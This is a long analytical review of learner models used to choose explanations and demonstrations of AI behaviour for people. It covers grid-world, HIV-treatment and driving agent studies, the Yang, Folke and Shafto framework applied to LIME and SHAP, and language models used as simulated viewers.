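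The imitator copies the action from the nearest demonstrated square. The goal inferrer starts with a model of how the agent moves and two possible goals, blue and red, with neither favored.

| Demonstrations | Squares the imitator predicts correctly | Squares the goal inferrer predicts correctly, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A step right, from any of the first four columns | 12 of 15 | 13.5 of 15 |
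| The stop on blue | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| A step right from the square beside red, and a step up from red | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

If there is room for only one demonstration, the imitator should see a step right, because that is the agent's most common action. That step doesn't help the goal inferrer, since the agent would take it on the way to either coloured square. The goal inferrer can identify the goal from the stop on blue, but an imitator who sees only the stop expects the agent to stop everywhere. Two demonstrations can include both the step and the stop, so the same pair works for both learners.

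### What a mismatch cost in simulations

Lage and colleagues tested what happens when a designer picks demonstrations for the wrong learner. They used three tasks:

- In a grid world of 81 tiles, five tile colours were worth between −100 and 100 points.
- In a small version of Pac-Man, there was one food pellet and one ghost.
- In a simulation of HIV treatment, six measurements described the patient, and the agent decided whether to give each of two drugs.

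The researchers picked demonstrations for each learner, showed each set to both learners, and repeated this 75 times. In most cases, each learner predicted the agent's actions much better from the demonstrations picked for it than from those picked for the other learner. The imitator was more accurate in Pac-Man and HIV treatment when each learner had its own demonstrations. The goal inferrer was more accurate in the grid world, where the imitator's only input was the colours of a tile and its neighbours, which did not show the direction of a distant reward.

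A mismatch mattered little in Pac-Man, where the goal inferrer did about as well with demonstrations chosen for the imitator as with those chosen for itself. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) had earlier reported simulations in which some sets of demonstrations held up better under a mismatch in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, but none did in the grid world. How much a designer needs to know about the viewer therefore depends on the task.

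For their study with people, Lage and colleagues chose one set of demonstrations for each simulated learner in the grid world and in HIV treatment. The table shows how accurately each learner predicted the agent's actions from these sets, first in all the situations not shown and then in the nine used to test people.

| Task | Demonstrations picked for | Imitator's accuracy | Goal inferrer's accuracy |
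|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitator | 89% (6 of 9) | 44% (3 of 9) |
| HIV treatment | Goal inferrer | 76% (3 of 9) | 91% (7 of 9) |
| Grid world | Imitator | 63% (7 of 9) | 20% (2 of 9) |
| Grid world | Goal inferrer | 24% (1 of 9) | 91% (9 of 9) |

### How people learned from the same demonstrations

The researchers recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one of the four sets, predicted three actions for practice and nine for the test, and then wrote how they had decided. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, the researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements, and drew each patient as a chart with six coloured bars.

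| Task | Fidelity with the imitator's demonstrations | Fidelity with the goal inferrer's demonstrations | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Grid world | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described copying the agent's action from similar charts, and only one described inferring a goal. Demonstrations chosen for an imitator worked better (p < .001), as they had in simulations of such viewers. Participants got about one more action right out of nine, compared with three more for the simulated imitator.

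Even this gain may overstate how much the choice of demonstrations usually matters, because participants were tested on nine situations where the choice made an unusually large difference. The wrong demonstrations halved the simulated imitator's score on those nine, but lowered its accuracy by only 13 points over all the HIV situations.

The match between demonstrations and learner also may not have produced the gain. The imitator's set contained 12 separate situations, while the goal inferrer's set contained four sequences of three consecutive situations. Consecutive charts probably look alike, so participants who saw the goal inferrer's set would have had fewer distinct cases to copy. Any varied selection might have worked as well as the imitator's set, and no group saw randomly chosen demonstrations.

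The disguise may also have made people more likely to copy the agent. One participant was "unsure what each bar represents (good or bad?)", which would make it hard to infer the agent's goal. The slides for *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) contrast Pac-Man, where the rewards obviously involve pellets and ghosts, with the HIV agent, whose reward appears only as question marks. A doctor who recognised the measurements might guess the goal at once. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a task may affect whether people copy an agent or infer its goal.

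In the grid world, 27% of participants described inferring a goal, usually reaching a blue tile, and 15% described copying. The other accounts were too vague to classify. Participants who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described copying (p < .001). The published averages imply that the remaining participants also scored about 27%. The overall average of 37% or 38% therefore combines a minority who understood the agent fairly well with a majority who did little better than guess. The participants who could name a goal may have paid more attention, so the gap does not show that inferring goals caused their success.

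The choice of demonstrations made no significant difference in the grid world (p = .24), even among people who inferred a goal. This contradicts the learner model, which predicted only two of nine actions from the imitator's demonstrations but all nine from its own. In the published responses, 8 of the 20 people who inferred a goal had seen the imitator's demonstrations, and one of them wrote that the agent "tries to get to blue in as few moves as possible".

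A possible reason is that people assume an agent is pursuing only one thing. The learner model instead has to estimate the value of five colours, which takes more evidence than identifying one favourite. The open challenges listed in the slides include a related idea, which is to add to the goal inferrer an assumption that only a few features matter (sparsity).

### Exact and approximate viewers of a simulated car

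Lage and colleagues built on *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), which modelled every viewer as a goal inferrer but varied how precisely the viewer reasons. The agent in the 2017 study was a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane road with one other car. Its objective weighed its distance from the other car against acceleration, changes of speed, turning and progress towards its goal.

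An exact viewer rules out every objective under which another manoeuvre would have scored even slightly better than the observed one. A single well-chosen example left this viewer with only the correct objective. Huang and colleagues doubted that people could tell the best manoeuvre from a nearly identical one, so they also built five approximate viewers. One of these keeps any objective whose best manoeuvre follows a path close to the observed one.

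The study analysed responses from 161 people, who each watched the examples picked for one of the six viewers. They then chose which of four manoeuvres matched the car's driving style in each of six new traffic situations, and rated their confidence. Higher confidence raised their score when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong.

The examples picked for the viewer who tolerates similar paths produced higher scores than those picked for the exact viewer (p = .025). However, the researchers chose this viewer for the comparison because it had performed best of the five, and a standard correction for that choice would raise the p-value to about .13. The examples picked for most of the other approximate viewers produced scores little better than those for the exact viewer.

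The approximate viewers that compared manoeuvres by their reward did worst, although the differences between the types of comparison were only marginally significant (p = .07). One of these viewers is mathematically equivalent to the goal inferrer that Lage and colleagues later used, which may help explain why their model described people in the grid world so poorly.

Huang and colleagues' main reservation was that inferring an objective does not fully describe how people extrapolate. If participants saw the car merge ahead of another car but never behind one, they tended to think it would always merge ahead. Someone inferring the car's objective would instead work out when merging behind becomes the better choice. The researchers suggest that people may partly copy what they see, consider more features than the model does, or first guess the car's general strategy and then fill in the details.

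### What the classifier studies add

Learner models for photographs had to account for what viewers already expected, but the two agent studies largely avoided this problem. In Huang and colleagues' study, viewers began by treating every objective as equally likely, and Lage and colleagues chose and disguised their tasks so that participants would have few expectations. Passengers in a real car, however, have firm ideas about good driving and may assume that the car follows them.

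Neither agent study tested whether simulated fidelity predicted people's answers from trial to trial, a test that Yang and colleagues ran with photographs. Both studies compared average scores between groups, which cannot show whether people reasoned in the way the learner model describes.

However, the classifier studies cannot show how people infer an objective, because a viewer can pick the right one of two labels without knowing why the AI chose it. An objective is a set of trade-offs that viewers cannot see, and many different objectives can produce the same actions. A viewer who infers the right objective must still plan with it to predict what the agent will do. If someone knows that a robot avoids mud but misjudges the shortest way around it, their prediction will be wrong even though they understand the robot's objective. Low fidelity can therefore come from poor inference or poor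 planning, a distinction that does not arise when viewers only have to infer a label.

### Newer models of the viewer

Later work on robots has tried to account for what the viewer already believes. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample beliefs that a viewer might hold about the robot's reward, work out what each would lead the viewer to expect, and favour demonstrations that depart from those expectations. If a viewer already expects the robot to always avoid mud, another detour teaches the viewer nothing, but a path straight through the mud shows that the penalty for mud is limited.

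Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, update these beliefs as teaching goes on. Their method, a particle filter, works in four steps:

1. Start with many guesses about the weights the viewer has in mind. Each guess is a particle.
2. After a demonstration, give more weight to the particles that agree with it and less to the others.
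3. Test the viewer on a new situation and adjust the weights to fit their answer.
4. Pick the next demonstrations to fill the gaps that the test revealed.

Step 3 adjusts the model to what a viewer has actually learned, whereas the learner models for classifiers relied only on assumptions about what viewers would learn.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used demonstrations that Lee and colleagues had generated with this model. To keep conditions equal, all 39 participants saw the same sequence instead of one adapted to their answers. They learned how a robot taxi delivers a package on a muddy grid and how another robot decides whether a skateboard is worth fetching. Coloured shapes represented the mud and other features. In the practice tests, one group predicted the robot's path, a second predicted the path and explained their prediction, and a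 third corrected a wrong path and explained the error.

The three groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they predicted correctly, either immediately (p = .53) or a day or so later (p = .87). The more useful result for learner models comes from the 25 participants who had to explain themselves. Narayan sorted them by the kind of explanation they gave most often:

| Most frequent kind of explanation | Participants |
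|---|---|
| Inferring rewards and costs | 15 |
| Restating the task or instructions | 4 |
| Describing confidence or confusion | 3 |
| Copying earlier demonstrations | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The 15 who reasoned about rewards and costs also predicted the robots better than most of the others, though the thesis reports no significance test for this comparison. Narayan concludes that the results support modelling viewers as people who infer goals. The results support this for these tasks, where movement has a visible cost and participants seem to have known that the robot was saving energy. Lage and colleagues' participants saw charts with unlabelled bars, which lacked such cues. Because everyone in Narayan's study saw the same demonstrations, it also cannot show that the particle filter picked better ones than a simpler method would have.

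Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, returned to the imitator. They wanted to help people decide when to take control from a self-driving car. To score a summary S, they trained a classifier on the actions in the summary and tested it on other moments from the car's driving:

$$\text{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{(s,a) \in \tilde{D}} \log P_{f_S}(a \mid s)$$

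Here $f_S$ is the trained classifier and $\tilde{D}$ is the set of other moments. The score is the average log probability that this simulated viewer assigns to the car's actual action, so it works much like simulated fidelity.

The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only sped up or only slowed down. In a study, 160 people watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary made up of five episodes. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would take over. Five of the pairs had a correct answer. People who had seen a high-scoring summary did better on these five (p = .02) and were more likely to recognise that the left lane needed attention. No group saw an ordinary summary for comparison.

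In a pilot study, participants saw a summary of an agent's behavior and had to identify the same agent among others. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to pick scenes with collisions, regardless of the car's speed or lane changes. The model misses this effect because its simulated imitator treats a crash like any other moment of driving, while for people a crash can outweigh everything else they have seen. Menkes and colleagues conclude that their scores may need additional rules of thumb.

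A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes a fully Bayesian goal inferrer, which starts from the user's current belief about the reward and tracks every reward function that could explain the demonstrations. The inferrer had not yet been tested on people.

Designers can also describe the policy in words so that viewers don't have to infer it. In *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), a language model describes the agent's goals and decision patterns. In a large user study, 75.5% of participants preferred these descriptions to summaries made of demonstrations. This result shows which explanations people preferred, not how faithfully the descriptions represent the agent. Still, a written goal is available both to viewers who would imitate the agent's actions and to those who would infer its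 goal from them.

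## How the learner models compare

The studies assumed very different viewers, from a near copy of the classifier to a person who adopts the simplest rule that fits.

| Case | Assumed learner | Target inference | Match with people | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (2018) | PLDA with the classifier's own parameters, lacking only the category centres | Centre of each emotion category | Correlation of 0.49 between simulated and human fidelity | 3 points of fidelity over random examples |
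| Everyday photographs (2021) | PLDA on the classifier's own features | Label of one photograph | Predicted people's fidelity when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong | Odds doubled over random examples when the AI was right; 5 points over no explanation, with maps included |
| Chest X-rays (2021) | The classifier's final rule, refitted to four X-rays | Diagnosis of one X-ray | Learner agreed with the AI almost always, people 75% of the time | No comparison for predictions |
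| Photographs that mislead classifiers (2021) | The classifier's own weights, adjusted by four examples | Label of one photograph | Not reported | Examples against no explanation: up 9 points on misleading photographs, down 9 when the AI was right |
| Saliency maps (2022) | A viewer who expects correct labels and compares the AI's map with their own | Label of one photograph | Rank correlation of 0.86 | 8 points over no map |
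| Rules about letters (2023) | A viewer who adopts the simplest rule that fits | A logical rule | Not reported | More rules identified than with random examples |
| HIV treatment agent (2019) | An imitator | The agent's policy | 45% fidelity for people, 67% for the learner | 12 points over demonstrations chosen for a goal inferrer |
| Grid-world agent (2019) | A goal inferrer | The agent's policy | 37% fidelity for people, 100% for the learner | None over demonstrations chosen for an imitator |

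Few of these numbers are directly comparable. The correlation is much stronger for saliency maps than for faces, but the saliency-map model started from other people's answers about the same photographs, whereas the learner model for faces used no data from people. Only the studies of faces, everyday photographs and letter rules compared chosen examples with random ones. None of the studies tested a copied learner against a psychological one on the same participants.

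### Learners copied from the target model

The first four learners in the table are built mostly from parts of the target model. Because that model already labels photographs, it can stand in for a person doing the same task. The designer therefore needs no data from people and can score any number of candidate sets.

Yang, Folke and Shafto point out that the learner model must have the same mathematical form as the target model if the target inference is an internal quantity of the target model, such as a category's centre. A learner model without category centres could not infer them. If the target inference is a label, any learner model that produces labels will work, so copying the target model's form is convenient but unnecessary.

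The drawback is that a copied learner represents a picture as the AI does, even when the AI's representation is wrong. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the learner puts the centre of "flagpole" at 0.5 and the centre of "barn" at −2. A person might learn the same centres from the examples but perceive one of the target photographs differently.

| Target photograph | Position in the AI's features | Position for a person | Copied learner's belief in "flagpole" | Person's belief in "flagpole" |
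|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flagpole, labelled correctly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A barn, labelled "flagpole" | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.91 | 0.20 |

The examples work equally well for both viewers on the flagpole, but only for the copied learner on the barn. The person has learned what the examples were meant to teach but still expects "barn", even without a prior belief that the AI will be right. Such a belief would lower the 0.20 further.

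This may partly explain why, in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, simulated fidelity predicted people's answers only when the AI was right. In those cases, the AI and the person usually give the picture the same label, so a learner model copied from the AI can look realistic. They tend to disagree when the AI is wrong, which is when an explanation is most needed.

The learners in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* and in the X-ray study by Folke and colleagues can both repeat the target model's mistakes, because the first uses that model's trained weights and the second uses its pixel scores. If AlbuNet mistook a chest drain for a sign of pneumothorax, the learner in the X-ray study would too, while a radiologist would recognise the drain.

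### Learners built from assumptions about people

A learner copied from the model being explained can score a million teaching sets, but it mispredicts how viewers respond when that model makes errors. The 2022 learner model avoids this problem by measuring what people expect and which parts of a picture they would highlight. It is more realistic but hard to use on that scale, because it cannot make predictions about a new photograph until more people have drawn on it.

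A learner that prefers simple rules requires the designer to list the features a rule can mention and decide which rules count as simple, but it doesn't require a copy of the target model or measurements from people. A designer can do this for pictures of three letters, but nobody can list the features for photographs of barns.

A preference for simplicity could still improve other learner models. In the grid world studied by Lage and colleagues, for example, the goal inferrer weighed five colours, while many people looked for a single favourite. People can also use very different features from a model. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions stated that it navigated only by colour. In the HIV task, some participants compared the overall shapes of the bar charts, while the learner model compared six separate measurements.

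### Splitting an explanation method into four parts

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) argue that every method for explaining AI contains a learner model, even if its designers never mention one. Their framework splits a method into the target inference, the explanation, the learner model and the teacher model, which is the rule for selecting an explanation. They apply it to LIME, SHAP, MMD-critic and other popular methods to show that it works for methods developed without any theory of teaching.

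LIME explains one decision by approximating the classifier with a simple weighted sum that holds only for inputs close to the one in question. For a photograph, it hides different parts, records the classifier's score each time, and finds weights that reproduce those scores. The barn photograph with two parts makes a small example. The classifier's score for "flagpole" was 0.8 with only the weathervane visible, 0.6 with both parts visible, and 0.1 with only the building or nothing visible. In the terms of the framework:

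- The target inference is how the classifier behaves near this photograph, represented here by the four scores.
- The explanation is a set of weights, one for each part of the photograph, plus a starting value.
- The learner model adds the weights of the visible parts to the starting value to predict each score. It then assigns the classifier's real scores a probability that falls as the prediction error grows.
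- The teacher model selects the weights with the highest teaching probability.

One way to turn the error into a probability is

$$P_L(\Theta \mid x) \propto e^{-E(x)/2s^2}$$

where E(x) is the sum of the squared errors and s sets how much error the learner tolerates. The table uses s = 0.1 and counts all four versions of the photograph equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to versions closer to the original. $P(x)$ favours explanations that mention only one part by two to one.

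| Explanation | Squared error | Learner term | P(x), relative | Teaching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.15, weathervane +0.6, building −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Start at 0.1, weathervane +0.6 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Start at 0.45, building −0.1 | 0.37 | almost 0 | 2 | almost 0 |

The explanation that mentions only the weathervane has the highest teaching probability because it is simpler, although it is slightly less accurate. Maximising the teaching probability is the same as minimising the error plus a penalty for complexity, which is how computer scientists normally describe LIME.

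The other two methods, SHAP and MMD-critic, fit the same scheme. SHAP also gives each feature a value, but requires the values plus the score with nothing visible to equal the classifier's output. In the barn example, the score with nothing visible is 0.1, and the values would be 0.6 for the weathervane and −0.1 for the building, so the total is the photograph's score of 0.6. MMD-critic selects images to represent a whole category.

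| Method | Target inference | Explanation | Learner model | Teacher model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The classifier's exact output for one input | A value for each feature | Adds up the values | Only one set of values meets the method's conditions, so it has a teaching probability of 1 |
| MMD-critic | How a category's images are distributed, as a neural network represents them | A few images from the training data | Compares the distribution suggested by these images with the real one | Picks typical images that bring the two distributions as close as possible, and "criticisms" that show where they differ |

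Comparing the methods also suggests new ones, such as keeping LIME's target inference but explaining it with a small decision tree. The framework also shows mismatches between what a method teaches and how researchers test it. LIME's target inference is about a single decision, but in one of its original tests, people judged which of two classifiers would work better on new data. Yang, Folke and Shafto suggest that such a test would need a different target inference, such as the difference between the two classifiers' predictions.

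### Testing each part

Yang, Folke and Shafto compare their proposal to unit testing, in which programmers check each piece of a program separately before combining the pieces. They argue that every test in their proposal must involve people, because an explanation is meant to change what people believe.

Researchers can test a target inference without a learner model by showing participants randomly drawn explanations. Suppose they use sets of two, three and four images to teach the labels of three photographs. If the same photograph is the hardest to predict at every set size, its difficulty probably comes from the target inference. If the order of difficulty changes with set size, researchers have to test the target inference and the type of explanation together.

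The type of explanation needs a separate test of how easily people understand it. Research on risk, for example, shows that people understand "3 out of 100" better than an equivalent conditional probability. Experts can often handle more complexity than novices, so the test has to involve the intended users.

Researchers should check both the learner model's assumptions about people's prior beliefs and its predictions of how people will respond. To test the predictions, they should show explanations across the full range of predicted quality, including some predicted to mislead. Suppose a learner model predicts 95% fidelity for every set of examples shown, and people reach 80%. People might have done as well with any other examples, or with none. If they also reach 80% with sets that have a predicted fidelity of 10%, the examples are not affecting them as the learner model predicts.

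The experiment with everyday photographs included such sets, but the X-ray study did not. The 2022 study included maps of varying quality, but its researchers did not select them to mislead.

The teacher model needs less testing, because the other parts and the weights $P(x)$ determine which explanations it selects. Researchers still need to check that the selected explanations have the intended effect. For high-stakes uses, Yang, Folke and Shafto recommend setting a pass mark in advance, such as requiring users to catch 95% of the AI's mistakes. In the experiment with everyday photographs, people with the full explanation anticipated 44% of the AI's mistakes. A test also has to include cases where people start with the wrong belief, since an explanation cannot improve a belief that is already correct.

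Testing the parts separately is meant to be faster. With five options for each of three parts, testing every combination would take 125 experiments, while testing each option once would take 15. This works only if a part behaves the same way in every combination, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. On adversarial photographs, for example, the effects of maps and examples were not additive. Yang, Folke and Shafto call the tests only "semi-independent" and leave the validity of recombined methods to future research.

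### Is a loss function a model of a person?

According to Yang, Folke and Shafto, the learner model in much of the literature on explanation is a loss function, which measures how far a program's output is from what the programmer wants. A sceptic could object that a loss function doesn't model a person just because it is called a learner. The formula used above for LIME can turn any measure of error into a probability, so a method will fit the framework whether or not it resembles human reasoning.

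In LIME, for example, the learner receives the exact weights and adds them up, but users see only the regions or words with positive weights, without the numbers. Yang, Folke and Shafto concede in a footnote that this display is, strictly speaking, a separate teaching problem, and that nobody has specified most of its parts. The learner model therefore covers the calculation of the weights but not the step where a person sees the explanation.

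The researchers reply that assumptions about the viewer exist whether or not anyone states them, and that stating them makes them testable. Their own work supports this. The 2021 experiment had an explicit learner model, so they could see where it failed, and a year later they replaced it with one that included people's expectations. They would have had less reason to compare the first model with people if they had described it only as a loss function.

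The reply gives a reason to state the learner model, but not to trust it before it has been tested. The objection still applies to LIME, SHAP and MMD-critic, because the framework paper contains no new experiments and does not show that the learner models it finds in those methods predict what people conclude.

### When the learner model is probably wrong

A designer who doubts the learner model can draw sets at random in proportion to their teaching probability, as Yang, Folke and Shafto suggest, instead of always showing the most probable set. This reduces the reliance on any one set that the model may have misjudged.

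| Teaching set | Learner model's belief in the target inference | Teaching probability | Real viewers' belief if the model misjudged A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

If the learner model is right, always showing A leads to an average belief of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for random draws. If the model is wrong about A, the average is 0.20 for always showing A and 0.53 for random draws. Random draws are better on average if the chance of this mistake is above about 22%. They also help viewers who ask for a second explanation, because always showing A would give them the same one again.

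Showing several sets also makes mistakes easier to find. In the 2016 experiment with outdoor scenes, the pair with the body of water stood out as a failure because other participants saw different pairs. If everyone had seen that pair, the researchers could not have told whether the problem was the pair or the whole method.

With a large pool, however, the plain teaching rule draws poor sets too often. Suppose 10,000 of a million candidate sets give the learner a belief of 0.9 and the rest give it 0.3. The poor sets so outnumber the good ones that the rule draws a good one only about 3% of the time. The studies of photographs and X-rays avoided this by choosing only among sets above a threshold. Another solution is to raise the learner's beliefs to a power, as in the original model of human teaching. With an exponent of 10, more than 99% of the draws would be good sets.

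Neither approach helps if the learner model is wrong about all the sets in the same way, as it may be in cases where the AI makes an error. Fixing this requires a better learner model or several different ones. Yang, Folke and Shafto propose separate learner models for different groups, such as engineers and clinicians, while keeping the target inference and the type of explanation the same.

They also suggest building common human biases into a component that can be added to any learner model. One such bias is learning more from information that supports an existing belief than from information that contradicts it. This bias could explain much of the gap in the experiment with everyday photographs, where people with the full explanation reached 0.44 on the AI's errors instead of the 0.66 expected if they had learned as the model did. If people gave contradicting evidence half its proper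 weight on the log-odds scale, a helpful set would double their odds on the AI's label instead of quadrupling them, and they would reach 0.49. Other explanations could produce the same figure.

Grouping people by occupation may not be enough, since people given the same instructions reasoned differently in the grid world. Lage and colleagues recommend involving each user in the selection to find out how that person reasons.

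### Language models and trained predictors as simulated viewers

Researchers can also replace an unreliable learner model with a program that predicts viewers' answers without a theory of how they think. In a 2021 study, Chen and colleagues (not the team that designed explanatory teaching sets) trained such a program to link explanations to outcomes. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang and colleagues criticise the study for making only a qualitative comparison with real users, whose data came from other laboratories.

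The 2026 CoAX study has since tested trained predictors more directly. They did worse than the model built from human strategies when participants saw only importance scores, but two of them did better than that model when participants also saw which label each attribute favoured. Modelling how people reason therefore helped most when the explanation left them more to work out.

Language models offer a way to simulate viewers without training a new program. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used them to compare explanations of text classifiers. The explanations described a classifier's decisions in terms of concepts, each represented by, for example, the five words that activated it most strongly. The simulated viewer went through three phases:

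1. It read a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that mattered to the classifier overall.
2. It saw example texts with the classifier's labels and, in some versions, the concepts behind each label.
3. It predicted the classifier's labels for new texts, without any explanation of those texts.

The score is the simulated viewer's fidelity. The third phase leaves out explanations because they could give away the answer, as the saliency maps may have done in the X-ray study. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars. They combined the results as if they were votes, and non-negative matrix factorisation came first. This method breaks the classifier's internal activity into parts that add together.

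Different language models ranked the methods consistently, but that doesn't show that people would rank them the same way. For evidence of agreement with people, Poché and colleagues relied on earlier work by De Bona and colleagues, which covered a single user study. They describe simulated viewers as a guide to which human studies are worth running, not as a substitute for them.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, provide much more evidence about how well learner models match people. They adapted five published user studies for 14 language models that can also process images, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as the original participants. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

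| Task in the human study | What the study compared | Average rank correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to make predictions | Counterfactual explanations, causal explanations, no explanation | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Classifying people with an AI's help | Similar cases, saliency scores, no AI advice | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
| Deciding whether to see a recommended film | Six types of explanation, including none | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
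| Improving a classifier by editing its training data | Three dashboards | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
| Considering advice after a rejected loan | Plans that required more or less change | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

The loan figure has a different meaning from the others. It shows that the models, like people, were less likely to follow plans that required bigger changes.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem where only three options were compared. Three options have six possible orders. One matches the human order exactly and two more give a correlation of 0.5, so a random order would score at least 0.5 half the time. For learning to make predictions, eight of the 14 models reproduced the exact human order, which is still well above the roughly two expected by chance. But models trained on similar text are likely to make similar mistakes, so they don't count as 14 independent tests.

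The human rankings are also uncertain. In the original learning study, participants scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with none. Kenny and colleagues treat this order as fixed, so their error margins don't account for the chance that another group of people would produce a different one. They also replaced the original topic, blood alcohol levels, with invented data because the models probably knew the real formula, so the models learned a different task from the people they were supposed to match.

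Kenny and colleagues explain when a simulated viewer with the wrong scores can still give the right order. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the errors in the simulated viewer's scores. The order is certain to survive if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

In the learning study, scores were 2.2 points higher with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. A language model that scored 10 points too high with counterfactual explanations would still rank the two correctly if it scored 11 points too high with causal ones, but it would reverse them if it scored 13 points too high. Simulated viewers should therefore be most reliable for explanations that differ greatly in their effects, and Kenny and colleagues advise using them to compare clearly different types of explanation.

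Bayesian teaching, by contrast, usually has to choose among many sets of the same type. Even between the best and average sets of faces, people's fidelity differed by only about 3 points. Kenny and colleagues' test also ranks average scores, which combine cases the AI gets right with cases it gets wrong, so it cannot show whether language models predict people's answers better than copied learners did when the AI is wrong. Asking one model the same question many times also does not reproduce the differences between people.

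Cost would also limit the use of language models. At the price Poché and colleagues paid, scoring a million teaching sets for one photograph would cost about $285, not counting the extra cost of processing images. A conventional learner model could instead narrow the million sets to 100, which a language model could compare for about three cents. Neither study tested whether language models can pick the better of two similar teaching sets, so a designer would first have to check their choices against people's answers.
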